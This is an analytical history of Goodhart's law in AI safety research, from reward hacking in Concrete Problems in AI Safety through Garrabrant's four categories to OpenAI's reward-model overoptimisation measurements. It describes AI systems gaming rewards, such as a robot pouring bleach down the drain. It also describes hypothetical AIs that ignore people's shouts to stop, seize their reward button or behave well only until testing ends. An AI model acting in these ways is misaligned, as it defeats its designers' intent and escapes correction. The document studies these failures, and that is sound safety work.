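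The law was mostly a label, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had complete arguments without it. But it did help explain why sensible designers make this mistake. Bostrom's programmers look careless, because anyone can see that a smile isn't happiness. Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about an observed regularity, and so about a proxy with a good record. In ordinary rescues, distance from a burning building is an excellent guide to safety, and a designer who tested the wish in Yudkowsky's example on past fires would find nothing wrong with it.

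The law also linked imaginary machines to real cases from factories and police departments. This made the worry easier to take seriously, but the human cases are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The people in them mostly knew what their superiors wanted and had their own reasons for doing something else, whereas the robot with the mango may not detect that anything is wrong.

### Pouring bleach down the drain

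The law reached a much wider research audience in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They wanted to turn worries about AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. One of these was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that is valid in some literal sense but defeats the designer's intent. They cited a case from 2002 in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and got a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

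Amodei and his colleagues list six sources of reward hacking, and Goodhart's law is the fourth. It applies when a designer chooses an objective that seems highly correlated with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation. In their example, a designer rewards an office-cleaning robot for using bleach, because under ordinary circumstances it cleans more when it uses more bleach. The robot may then use more than it needs, or pour bleach down the drain.

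With invented figures, suppose the robot normally uses one litre of bleach to clean ten rooms, and gets one point per litre:

| What the robot does | Bleach used | Reward | Rooms cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleans normally | 1 litre | 1 | 10 |
| Cleans wastefully | 5 litres | 5 | 10 |
| Empties the store cupboard into the drain | 20 litres | 20 | 0 |

The causal point in *Goodhart's Law and Genies* explains the result. Cleaning uses up bleach, but a robot can also use up bleach without cleaning anything.

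"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes the law as a correlation that breaks under pressure, which is close to Goodhart's 1975 sentence. It then quotes the law as saying that a metric used as a target "ceases to be a good metric". This wording is close to Strathern's 1997 sentence, which has "measure" instead of "metric", but the paper doesn't mention Strathern. It cites the 1984 version of Goodhart's "Problems of Monetary Management", which does not contain the quoted words.

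They gave the law a fairly narrow meaning, but it is hard to keep it that narrow. They note that feedback loops, another item on the list, can be a special case of it. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type will make those adverts more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts are useful. The first item, partially observed goals, looks like another special case. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, which breaks a correlation between visible mess and actual mess that had held before. By 2022, when Skalse and colleagues described how people used the name, it had come to cover the whole subject.

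Amodei and colleagues thought that failures from bad objectives had general causes that researchers could study, rather than each being just one designer's blunder. A named law with a long history outside computing suited that argument, though their case didn't depend on it.

Some of the remedies that AI safety writers proposed had already come up in the comments on the 2010 posts. One of blogospheroid's readers suggested that managers keep the proxy secret, pay a bounty to the first employee who guessed it, and then switch to another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes a version for machines, in which designers prevent an AI from learning how its reward is generated. This might stop deliberate gaming, but it would do less to prevent gaming that arises from training, which reinforces whatever scores well whether or not the AI has learned how the reward works.

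One of Alexandros's readers suggested multiplying several metrics together instead of adding them, so that nobody could succeed by raising one and neglecting the rest. Scores of 10, 10 and 10 add up to 30, as do scores of 28, 1 and 1, but the first set multiplies to 1,000 and the second to 28. The 2016 paper also recommends combining rewards, perhaps by taking the lowest, but warns that some bad behaviour could score well on all of them at once.

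### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky worked out the best argument of this period in *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated article for Arbital, a short-lived website of technical explanations. The article gives the 1997 sentence as "a standard formulation" of the law, without naming Strathern, and then gives the 1975 sentence, with one word changed, as Goodhart's original. But its argument starts from auctions.

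Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high, because the highest bidder wins. The same thing happens to one person who estimates the value of many options and takes the best-looking one. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If every option is really worth $10 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2, the averages are roughly as follows:

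| Options considered | Estimate for the best-looking option | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10 |
| 10 | $13.10 | $10 |
| 1,000 | $16.50 | $10 |
| 1,000,000 | $19.70 | $10 |

The chooser is disappointed but no worse off, since all the options are equally good. The chooser can lose out when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Yudkowsky takes five safe actions worth $10 each and adds five that would each lose $20, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. With these figures, someone who trusts the estimates will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, and its estimated value will average a little over $100.

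Let *V* be what people truly value and *U* the function that an AI maximises, which its makers hoped would match *V*. *U* equals *V* plus an error, so an option can score highly on *U* because it is good or because the error is large. A search for the highest *U* therefore tends to find options where *U* exceeds *V*, even if *U* is right on average and the AI isn't malicious. A more capable AI searches more options, so it finds errors that a weaker one would have missed.

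Yudkowsky argues that treating *U* as an estimate and having the AI keep improving it may not be enough. He adds *T*, the formal target that the makers give the AI to learn about. *U* gets closer to *T* with experience, but this doesn't help if *T* itself differs from *V*. Suppose the makers define human values as whatever human brains want most. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as evidence and leaves the cat alone when someone objects. Later it scans a brain, concludes that the answer is heroin, and ignores shouts of "stop!" because they give it no new information about *T*. Its uncertainty had protected people from the mistake in the definition until it learned more.

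Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet set out convincingly when the curse applies. He credited Scott Garrabrant with a case in which it does little harm. In this case, the proxy and the goal both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. An option whose proxy score is 4 standard deviations above average will, on average, be 2 standard deviations above average on the goal. The proxy score overstates how good the option is, but choosing the highest score is still the best policy, and a wider search still finds better options.

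The smile maximiser, by contrast, would make microscopic smiley faces, which yield an enormous number of smiles and no happiness. Optimising for happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but only a tiny fraction of the possible number. Yudkowsky took this asymmetry as a clue to the missing condition.

Here Goodhart's law is mostly a name for the problem, and the explanation comes from the optimizer's curse. The curse arises from selection, as pupil B's flattering exam score did. In Yudkowsky's basic case, the AI chooses badly from a fixed set of options with fixed estimates, whereas the companies that inflated M3 changed what they did.

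### Manheim on why people use proxies

Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's makers would have to use a proxy. David Manheim asked why people use proxies at all in two essays for the blog Ribbonfarm, published in June and September 2016. The first, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, opens with his failure to teach his three-year-old son to measure an envelope. The boy could compare two things directly but could not use a measurement to compare them indirectly, and he eventually tried to put the paper in the envelope.

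Manheim later summarised both essays in a comment under *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*. He wrote that people have good reason to replace complex goals with simple metrics, but that an oversimplified goal leaves flexibility that others can abuse. He was partly disagreeing with a reader who had offered other reasons for using proxies: a goal may be hard to put into words, expensive to measure or hard to commit to. For example, a police chief may know exactly what a safe neighbourhood is, but officers can't check that safety is what earns a raise, so the chief might do better to reward hours worked, which everyone can verify.

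This makes the law harder to escape than blogospheroid had hoped. Even a perfect definition of the goal wouldn't help a police chief whose officers don't trust how it is applied.

### From policy to "optimization pressure"

LessWrong's wiki had an entry on the law by about the end of May 2010, when a reader of Alexandros's follow-up announced a "new stub article". The old version of the entry, *Goodhart's law*, uses the "information content" wording and covers only policy. According to LessWrong's revision history, editors replaced almost all of it, changing the "indicator of success" to a "proxy for some value" and the policy to "optimization pressure". They also added a paragraph warning that a powerful AI could be dangerous even if it optimised a generally good proxy for what people care about.

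The new definition probably came several years after the arguments it suits. The rewritten entry refers to Garrabrant's classification of December 2017, and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, had adapted the new wording for its own entry, *Goodhart's law*, by 5 October 2022, so the change was most likely made between those dates. By then Amodei and colleagues had already written about objectives that fail when "strongly optimized", and Yudkowsky had written about what "optimization pressure" does to small mistakes.

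A policy governs people, but a computer can put optimisation pressure on a proxy with nobody else involved. The editors' definition therefore covers the mango example and the optimizer's curse, which the old definition excluded. The editors also kept the certainty of the 1997 sentence by writing that the proxy "will cease to be a good proxy". Garrabrant's normal distribution is a counterexample, because the highest-scoring option there remains the best choice however hard anyone searches.

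## The taxonomies of 2017 to 2019

Yudkowsky had left open the question of when optimising a proxy does serious harm. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave part of an answer on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated each with basketball, where height is a good but imperfect proxy for ability.

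| Category | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing by the proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal | The tallest player is rarely the best |
| Extremal | The relationship fails at extreme values | The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does nothing for the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
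| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy | Hopeful players lie about their height |

(In the causal example, height is the goal and skill at basketball is the proxy.)

In March 2018 Garrabrant announced on MIRI's website that David Manheim had helped write up the scheme as a paper (*New paper*, 2018). Manheim and Garrabrant revised it until February 2019. They added subtypes, with a small model for most of them, and called whoever is in charge the "regulator". They acknowledged that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed.

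In "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. Some of their models don't meet this definition.

### Regressional Goodhart

The model for the regressional category is one line:

*M* = *G* + normal(*μ*, *σ*²)

The proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², much as Yudkowsky's *U* equals *V* plus an error.

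Manheim and Garrabrant don't say how *G* varies, so their model alone gives no numbers. Suppose that *G* is also normally distributed and independent of the noise, and that both have a mean of zero and the same variance. The score *M* is then the sum of two quantities with the same distribution, so on average each contributes half, and the expected value of *G* is *M*/2. An option that scores 4 has an average *G* of 2, and one that scores 6 has an average *G* of 3.

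The shortfall grows with the score, but the goal still rises. The highest score is therefore still the best choice, as in the normally distributed case that Yudkowsky described. Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever a proxy is inexact.

The relationship between goal and proxy also probably doesn't collapse. Under these assumptions, their correlation is 0.71 across all options and about 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth, whose scores are close together. This makes the proxy less useful for ranking those top options. But the expected value of the goal is half the score at every level, so a regulator who knew this rule before selecting can keep using it afterwards.

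The result depends on the assumptions. For example, if *G* can only be +1 or −1, with even odds, and the noise has a variance of 1, options that score 4 and 6 are both worth almost exactly 1. Manheim and Garrabrant's remark that the proxy is unbiased is true only if *μ* is zero.

The option with the highest score is also not always the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an AI that is part of the world it acts on, gives an example in which the goal has a variance of 1 and the proxy is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. An option that scores 10.5 is then almost certainly worth 0.5, while one that scores −8.8 is almost certainly worth 1.2, so someone who knows how the noise works will prefer the lower score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that goal and proxy can even be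 negatively correlated among the top scores under some kinds of heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are fairly common.

### Regression, curses and tails

The idea behind regressional Goodhart is much older than Goodhart's law. Francis Galton reported in 1885 that very tall parents have children who are tall but, on average, closer to average height than their parents. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens even without an optimiser, when two quantities are imperfectly correlated and we look at cases where one of them is extreme.

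The optimizer's curse, which Yudkowsky had used, adds a decision-maker who trusts the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, or at best to none, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Write *V* for an option's estimated value and *v* for its true value. Then:

*V*(chosen) − *v*(chosen) ≥ *V*(chosen) − *v*(best) ≥ *V*(best) − *v*(best)

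The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because the chosen option has the highest estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

The disappointment is smaller if the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. (Smith and Winkler got the figures for that case wrong, as their 2007 correction explains. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, still reproduces the old ones.)

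Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. Suppose two equally good plans for an oil field each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision-maker will choose a plan with an inflated estimate. If both estimates rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, they are too high or too low together, so the chance falls to 50% and the average disappointment is zero.

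Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. In the example with equal variances, this lowers a score of 4 to 2. The regulator still chooses the same option but is no longer disappointed.

The adjustment can change which action is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others, as in Yudkowsky's example of five safe actions and five bad ones. Ben-Haim questions where the prior expectations needed for the adjustment would come from.

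The history of the optimizer's curse also shows how much a name matters. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, traces the term to Smith and Winkler. The statistician recalls co-writing an article with "a lot of overlap", "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which came out a year after theirs. Other researchers have cited it three times in about twenty years, and the statistician suspects the title is the reason.

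Manheim and Garrabrant also call regressional Goodhart "tails come apart", a name they take from Gregory Lewis's 2014 LessWrong post *Why the tails come apart*. Lewis wanted to know why the tallest men aren't the best basketball players and the players with the fastest serves aren't the best at tennis. He thought this pattern was too common to be explained by too much of a good thing doing harm, so he looked for a more general explanation.

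In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. Roughly one person in 44 is at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so there are probably none among the 10 but should be about eleven among the 500. Each of those eleven has a total of at least 5, and so is richer than a typical member of the 10, whose total is 4. The 10 are still richer on average, so they are the better bet for someone who knows only how intelligent each person is.

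(The post contains a slip. Lewis says that with an "R-square" of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above average on one factor should be 2 above on the outcome. That is right for a correlation of 0.5. If the square of the correlation is 0.5, the answer is about 2.8.)

Lewis never mentions Goodhart. One reader who thought of the post as a statement of Goodhart's law later had trouble finding it because they had searched for the law by name.

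The two modern precursors describe different problems. The optimizer's curse is the tendency to expect too much from the chosen option, which a good prior corrects. Lewis argues that the chosen option probably isn't the best one, even when the chooser's expectations are realistic.

### Extremal Goodhart

Lewis had set aside cases in which more of the proxy does harm. Garrabrant put them in a separate category, extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

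In "model insufficiency", the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is accurate only near the cases already observed. The paper prints the model as *M* = *G*(*s*ᵢ) + *G*′(*s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is an observed state and *G*′ the slope of the goal there. But this expression has the same value for every state, so nobody could select by it. Manheim and Garrabrant must have meant the tangent line:

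*M*(*s*) = *G*(*s*ᵢ) + *G*′(*s*ᵢ) × (*s* − *s*ᵢ)

Suppose the benefit of a medicine is 10*s* − *s*², where *s* is the number of doses, and a doctor has only seen patients who took about one. At one dose the benefit is 9 and the slope is 8, so the doctor predicts a benefit of 9 + 8(*s* − 1).

| Doses | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 |
| 5 | 41 | 25 |
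| 8 | 65 | 16 |
| 10 | 81 | 0 |

The prediction is accurate for small changes, and following it helps up to five doses. Each dose after that makes the patient worse, while the predicted benefit keeps rising. Unlike regressional Goodhart, this failure can leave the regulator worse off than if nobody had optimised.

In a "change in regime", even a correct understanding of the observed region fails beyond some boundary, because the system behaves differently there. Manheim and Garrabrant give examples from meteorology. A gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

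Their equation for this sets *G* = *M* + *x* up to some threshold *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. This only adds a jump at the threshold. If *a* is 10, *x* is 0 and *y* is −5, the goal falls from 10 to 6 as the proxy rises from 10 to 11, but then rises point for point with the proxy. At a proxy score of 16 the goal is 11, higher than before the drop. A regulator in this model can recover the loss by optimising harder, which is the opposite of what the category warns about. To model that failure, the equation also needs a different slope above the threshold, or a maximum proxy score soon after it.

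Garrabrant's mathematical example from 2017 works better. In it, the goal and the proxy are both normally distributed and positively correlated, but no option can lie outside a large circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a circle of radius 10, an option with a proxy score of 5 has a goal value of about 4, and one with a score of 7 has a goal value of about 5.6. But the circle limits the goal value to 4.4 at a score of 9, and to 1.4 at 9.9. A long enough search for the highest proxy score ends near 10, where the goal value is close to zero. Nobody would have predicted this from ordinary data, because options this extreme almost never appear in it.

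### Causal Goodhart

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, but causal Goodhart requires intervention. Garrabrant tests for the causal kind by asking whether the problem would go away if the regulator only selected naturally occurring cases with a high proxy score. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a person carries an umbrella to make it rain. This doesn't work, but the person could find rainy days by looking for days when other people carry umbrellas.

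Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points of intervention.

| Where the regulator intervenes | Normal order of causes | School example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cause | Exam technique affects the results of two tests | Train pupils in exam technique |
| Intermediary | Knowledge affects answers, which affect the mark | Dictate the answers |
| The metric itself | Knowledge affects the mark | Change the mark |

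The shared cause is the least harmful of these. Suppose goal and metric each equal a common factor *X* plus an independent error, and that *X* and both errors have a variance of 1. The correlation between goal and metric is then 0.5. If the regulator now sets *X* to 3 for everyone, the average goal rises to 3, as the regulator wanted, and so does the average metric. But only the two errors still vary, so the correlation falls to zero and the metric no longer helps predict the goal.

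The paper's commentary doesn't quite fit this model. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the metric "no longer has a causal relationship" to the goal, but when the two share a cause, neither ever caused the other. They also warn that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones, but in the model, setting *X* to 6 is twice as good as setting it to 3. Their warning may well be right about real exams, but it needs a further assumption, such as that pupils miss lessons during the training.

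They are also inconsistent about the role of ignorance. They first say that causal Goodhart needs no uncertainty or mistaken beliefs, and later attribute it to misunderstanding or a lack of foresight. These claims can both be true if the first is about whether the measure fails and the second is about whether the failure is a surprise. Changing the marks makes them useless whether or not the teacher understands why, but only a teacher who doesn't understand will be surprised.

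One of their examples, a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, doesn't seem to fit any of the three types. The windmills slow the wind, which reduces what the regulator wanted but leaves the old measurements unchanged.

Garrabrant said in 2017 that he had no good AI example of causal Goodhart, although Amodei and colleagues had published one eighteen months earlier. In their example, a cleaning robot earns points by pouring bleach down the drain.

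When a regulator misunderstands the causes but only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the result as regressional or extremal. For instance, if marks depend on handwriting as well as knowledge, a school that selects by marks gets some pupils who merely have neat handwriting, because handwriting adds ordinary noise to the marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this becomes causal only once something makes answers longer without making them more informative, since picking long answers from an existing set should still turn up informative ones.

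### Adversarial Goodhart

The remaining category involves another party, which the paper calls the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant call it "adversarial misalignment" if the agent has its own goal and the regulator has given it no incentive, and a cobra effect if the regulator rewards the agent according to the metric.

They name their model of adversarial misalignment after Campbell's law:

*M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*

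*M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*

R stands for the regulator and A for the agent. The regulator's metric is its goal plus noise *X*, as in the regressional model. The agent knows this and selects first, using its own goal multiplied by the same noise.

Suppose a firm hires by interview score, which is ability plus charm. A recruiter draws up the shortlist and secretly wants the firm to hire people loyal to him. Charm and loyalty are each +1 or −1.

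| Candidate | Charm | Loyalty | Product | Shortlist | After the interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charming and loyal | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Hired if able |
| Charming and disloyal | +1 | −1 | −1 | No | – |
| Charmless and loyal | −1 | +1 | −1 | No | – |
| Charmless and disloyal | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes | Rejected |

Half the people on the shortlist are loyal to the recruiter and half are not, so an inspector who checked it for loyalty would find nothing odd. But the firm hires only candidates who are both able and charming, and all of those are loyal to the recruiter, so the firm's own criteria select the people the recruiter wanted.

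According to the paper, the agent's goal and metric are uncorrelated over all states but positively correlated among the states the regulator selects. This is correct if the agent's goal varies independently of the rest and *μ*, the average of *X*, is zero. If *μ* is positive, the goal and metric are correlated even before the regulator selects any states, and the manipulation is easier to spot.

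Manheim and Garrabrant add that the agent's selection makes the metric less useful to the regulator. That doesn't happen in the hiring example, since everyone hired is still able, and the firm suffers only if loyalty to the recruiter is bad for it. They are right when the noise is normally distributed, because the agent favours states in which *X* is far from zero in either direction, and the regulator's metric becomes noisier. Garrabrant's 2017 version avoided the issue by assuming that the two goals compete for the same resources.

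Campbell's name fits the model poorly, because most of his cases are cobra effects by the paper's own definitions. They involved people whose superiors judged or paid them by an indicator, such as the contractors in Texarkana who taught the answers to the test.

The term "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". In a "normal" cobra effect, the agent exploits a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. In a "non-causal" one, the agent raises the metric only by selection. A school paid according to its average exam result produces a normal cobra effect if it coaches pupils in the question format, and a non-causal one if it enters only pupils who did well in the mock exam.

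The paper gives the same equation for both types, in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The equation describes the agent's incentive, which is the same in both types, but omits how the agent responds to it, which is the only difference between them.

### How the categories overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the categories often occur together. The overlap goes further than that, because adversarial Goodhart answers a different question from the others. The regressional, extremal and causal categories are about how the link between goal and proxy fails, and the adversarial category is about who makes it fail. The paper says as much when it notes that agents can produce their effects through any of the earlier mechanisms. Its terms fit better in a grid than in a list:

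| How the link fails | The regulator does it | An agent does it for its own ends | An agent does it for the regulator's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection for noise | Regressional | Adversarial misalignment | Non-causal cobra effect |
| Selection beyond the familiar range | Extremal | Adversarial misalignment | Non-causal cobra effect |
| Intervention | Causal | Adversarial misalignment | Normal cobra effect |

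Manheim moved towards this arrangement in October 2018 with *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. He still counted four kinds of failure for a single agent, but he split extremal Goodhart into its two subtypes to reach that number, and he treated failures involving several agents separately. He also called the single-agent list complete, although the original claim had been that there were "at least" four.

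In December 2019, Manheim responded to a LessWrong critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, by saying that the 2018 paper had been "very clear" that its account of adversarial Goodhart needed more work. The paper's wording is milder, mentioning only "further dynamics worth exploring".

### Early readers

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant made the scheme part of a larger research programme. They present Goodhart's law as one obstacle to building a more capable successor that one can trust. They quote the 1975 sentence but use the law to mean that optimisation amplifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

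They also wrote that, roughly speaking, the mechanisms start to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This order would matter a great deal for testing, because a developer could fix every problem visible in a weak system and still face the worst ones in a stronger system. They placed the last two late because extremal failures may not appear until a search moves beyond familiar conditions, and an adversary may behave well until the tests are over.

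The ranking doesn't hold in general, since police officers and factory managers can produce adversarial Goodhart with very little optimisation power. But Demski and Garrabrant were thinking mainly of adversaries that come from the search itself. A search through a large enough space of possible programs may find one that pursues its own ends, but only a powerful search is likely to do so.

They also recommended Bayesian estimates as a remedy for regressional Goodhart, but warned that these are often too hard to compute and are reliable only if the prior allows for how the world really is. For extremal Goodhart they described quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted set of options, instead of taking the option with the highest proxy score. If the proxy overrates options in the whole set by at most *c* on average,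 it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most *c*/*f* on average, since in the worst case all the error is in the top fraction. With an average error of 0.02, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.2, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 2. It is difficult to find a trusted set and to know its average error. Demski and Garrabrant also worried that a developer could keep lowering *f* and see better and better results until the system suddenly failed.

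They weren't sure that four categories were enough. An AI that learns from a reward button has a reason to seize the button, and one that learns from human preferences may have a reason to change those preferences. They thought these cases might be extremal Goodhart, causal Goodhart, "a fifth, or something all its own".

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) summarised the scheme in one paragraph of *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, a paper about more immediate concerns such as recommendation algorithms, essay-grading software and hospital targets. They said that in regressional Goodhart the difference between proxy and goal "is important", but did not mention that selecting on the proxy also favours that difference. They described causal Goodhart as a non-causal relationship in which intervening on one thing may not affect the other, which is closer to Garrabrant's 2017 wording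 than to the paper they cite.

Thomas and Uminsky grouped their cases under plainer headings than the four categories, such as that people will game metrics and that metrics favour the short term. Some of their cases still fit the categories well. One is a study in which medical records seemed to show that accidental injuries and colonoscopies predict strokes. The researchers had data only on diagnoses, not on strokes themselves, and diagnoses also depend on who goes to the doctor. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the metric had an additional cause that the model ignored. In another case, English hospitals met a target for waiting times by cancelling operations to staff their emergency departments, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as a normal cobra effect.

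## Measuring and proving versions of the law, 2022 to 2026

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote equations for their categories but took no measurements. OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published measurements in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They quote the 1997 sentence as Goodhart's law but tested a more specific claim, that optimising a proxy too far makes the true result worse. They call this overoptimisation.

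### A gold model in place of human judges

OpenAI wanted its language models to give helpful and accurate answers, which people have to check carefully. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the company therefore trained a reward model to predict people's preferences. Finding where optimising such a model goes wrong would require expensive new human judgments at every stage.

Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used its scores to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

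They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is pure selection. In reinforcement learning, a computer repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the final distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain *R* in the gold score followed these curves:

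best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Roughly, *α* is how fast the gold score improves at first and *β* is how strongly further optimisation works against it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, with a height of *α*²/4*β*. (A caption in the paper gives the first expression as the height.) Here are two proxies with invented coefficients:

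| Proxy reward model | *α* | *β* | Peak at *d* | Answers compared at the peak | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | 0.6 | 0.15 | 2 | About 150 | 0.6 |
| Larger | 0.6 | 0.10 | 3 | About 22,000 | 0.9 |

The real proxies behaved much like this. As the reward model grew, *β* shrank smoothly, and the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

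The best-of-*n* curve is more convincing than the reinforcement-learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold model rated at 0.48. With a hundred, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model rated at −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated at 0.55, above the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many such questions. The gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgment, as its score for the pothole suggests, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that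 their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Up to the peak, the proxy is already a target but still a useful guide, which contradicts the 1997 sentence if read literally. The 1975 sentence fits better because it mentions pressure.

### Which categories they measured

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret their two coefficients. Independent, normally distributed noise alone would make the gold score lag behind the proxy score but never fall. They therefore attributed the initial lag, which affects *α*, to regressional Goodhart. They attributed the later fall, and most of *β*, to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They expected causal Goodhart to look the same as regressional Goodhart.

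Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart because they considered their GPT-3-generation models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

This is a plausible reading of the two fitted numbers, but the researchers didn't measure the causes separately. They note that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall.

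### Sohl-Dickstein's strong version

On 6 November 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave overoptimisation another name, the "strong version of Goodhart's law", in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022). He proposed that if people optimise a target effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse", and he meant much worse than if nobody had optimised at all.

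Neither the 1975 nor the 1997 sentence makes this claim. A regularity or a measure can fail while the goal stays where it was, as in the example of the four coached pupils. Campbell came closer with his claim that indicators corrupt the process they monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant had also described metrics that people use until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Sohl-Dickstein seems to have been the first to state the harm as a version of the law and call it "strong", but other people had noticed it before. (*Goodhart's Law Corrupts Every Metric*, a web page, credits his sentence to Strathern.)

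He modeled the strong version on overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training data while it gets worse on new data. He fitted curves to ten data points using models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters. The 4-parameter model couldn't match the points exactly but stayed close to them. The 10,000-parameter model matched them and was smooth in between. Only the 10-parameter model, which had just enough parameters to hit every point, swung wildly everywhere else. The harm isn't inevitable even in his own demonstration, so "will grow worse" is too strong. He added that bigger models might not reassure people worried about a very powerful AI with the wrong goal.

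Sohl-Dickstein considered Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" the closest existing idea but rejected its mechanism, because he thought the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens but not why the goal gets worse in absolute terms. He is right when all the estimates are equally noisy, but not in Yudkowsky's example of five safe actions and five bad ones with much noisier estimates, where choosing at random loses $5 on average and trusting the estimates loses about $17.

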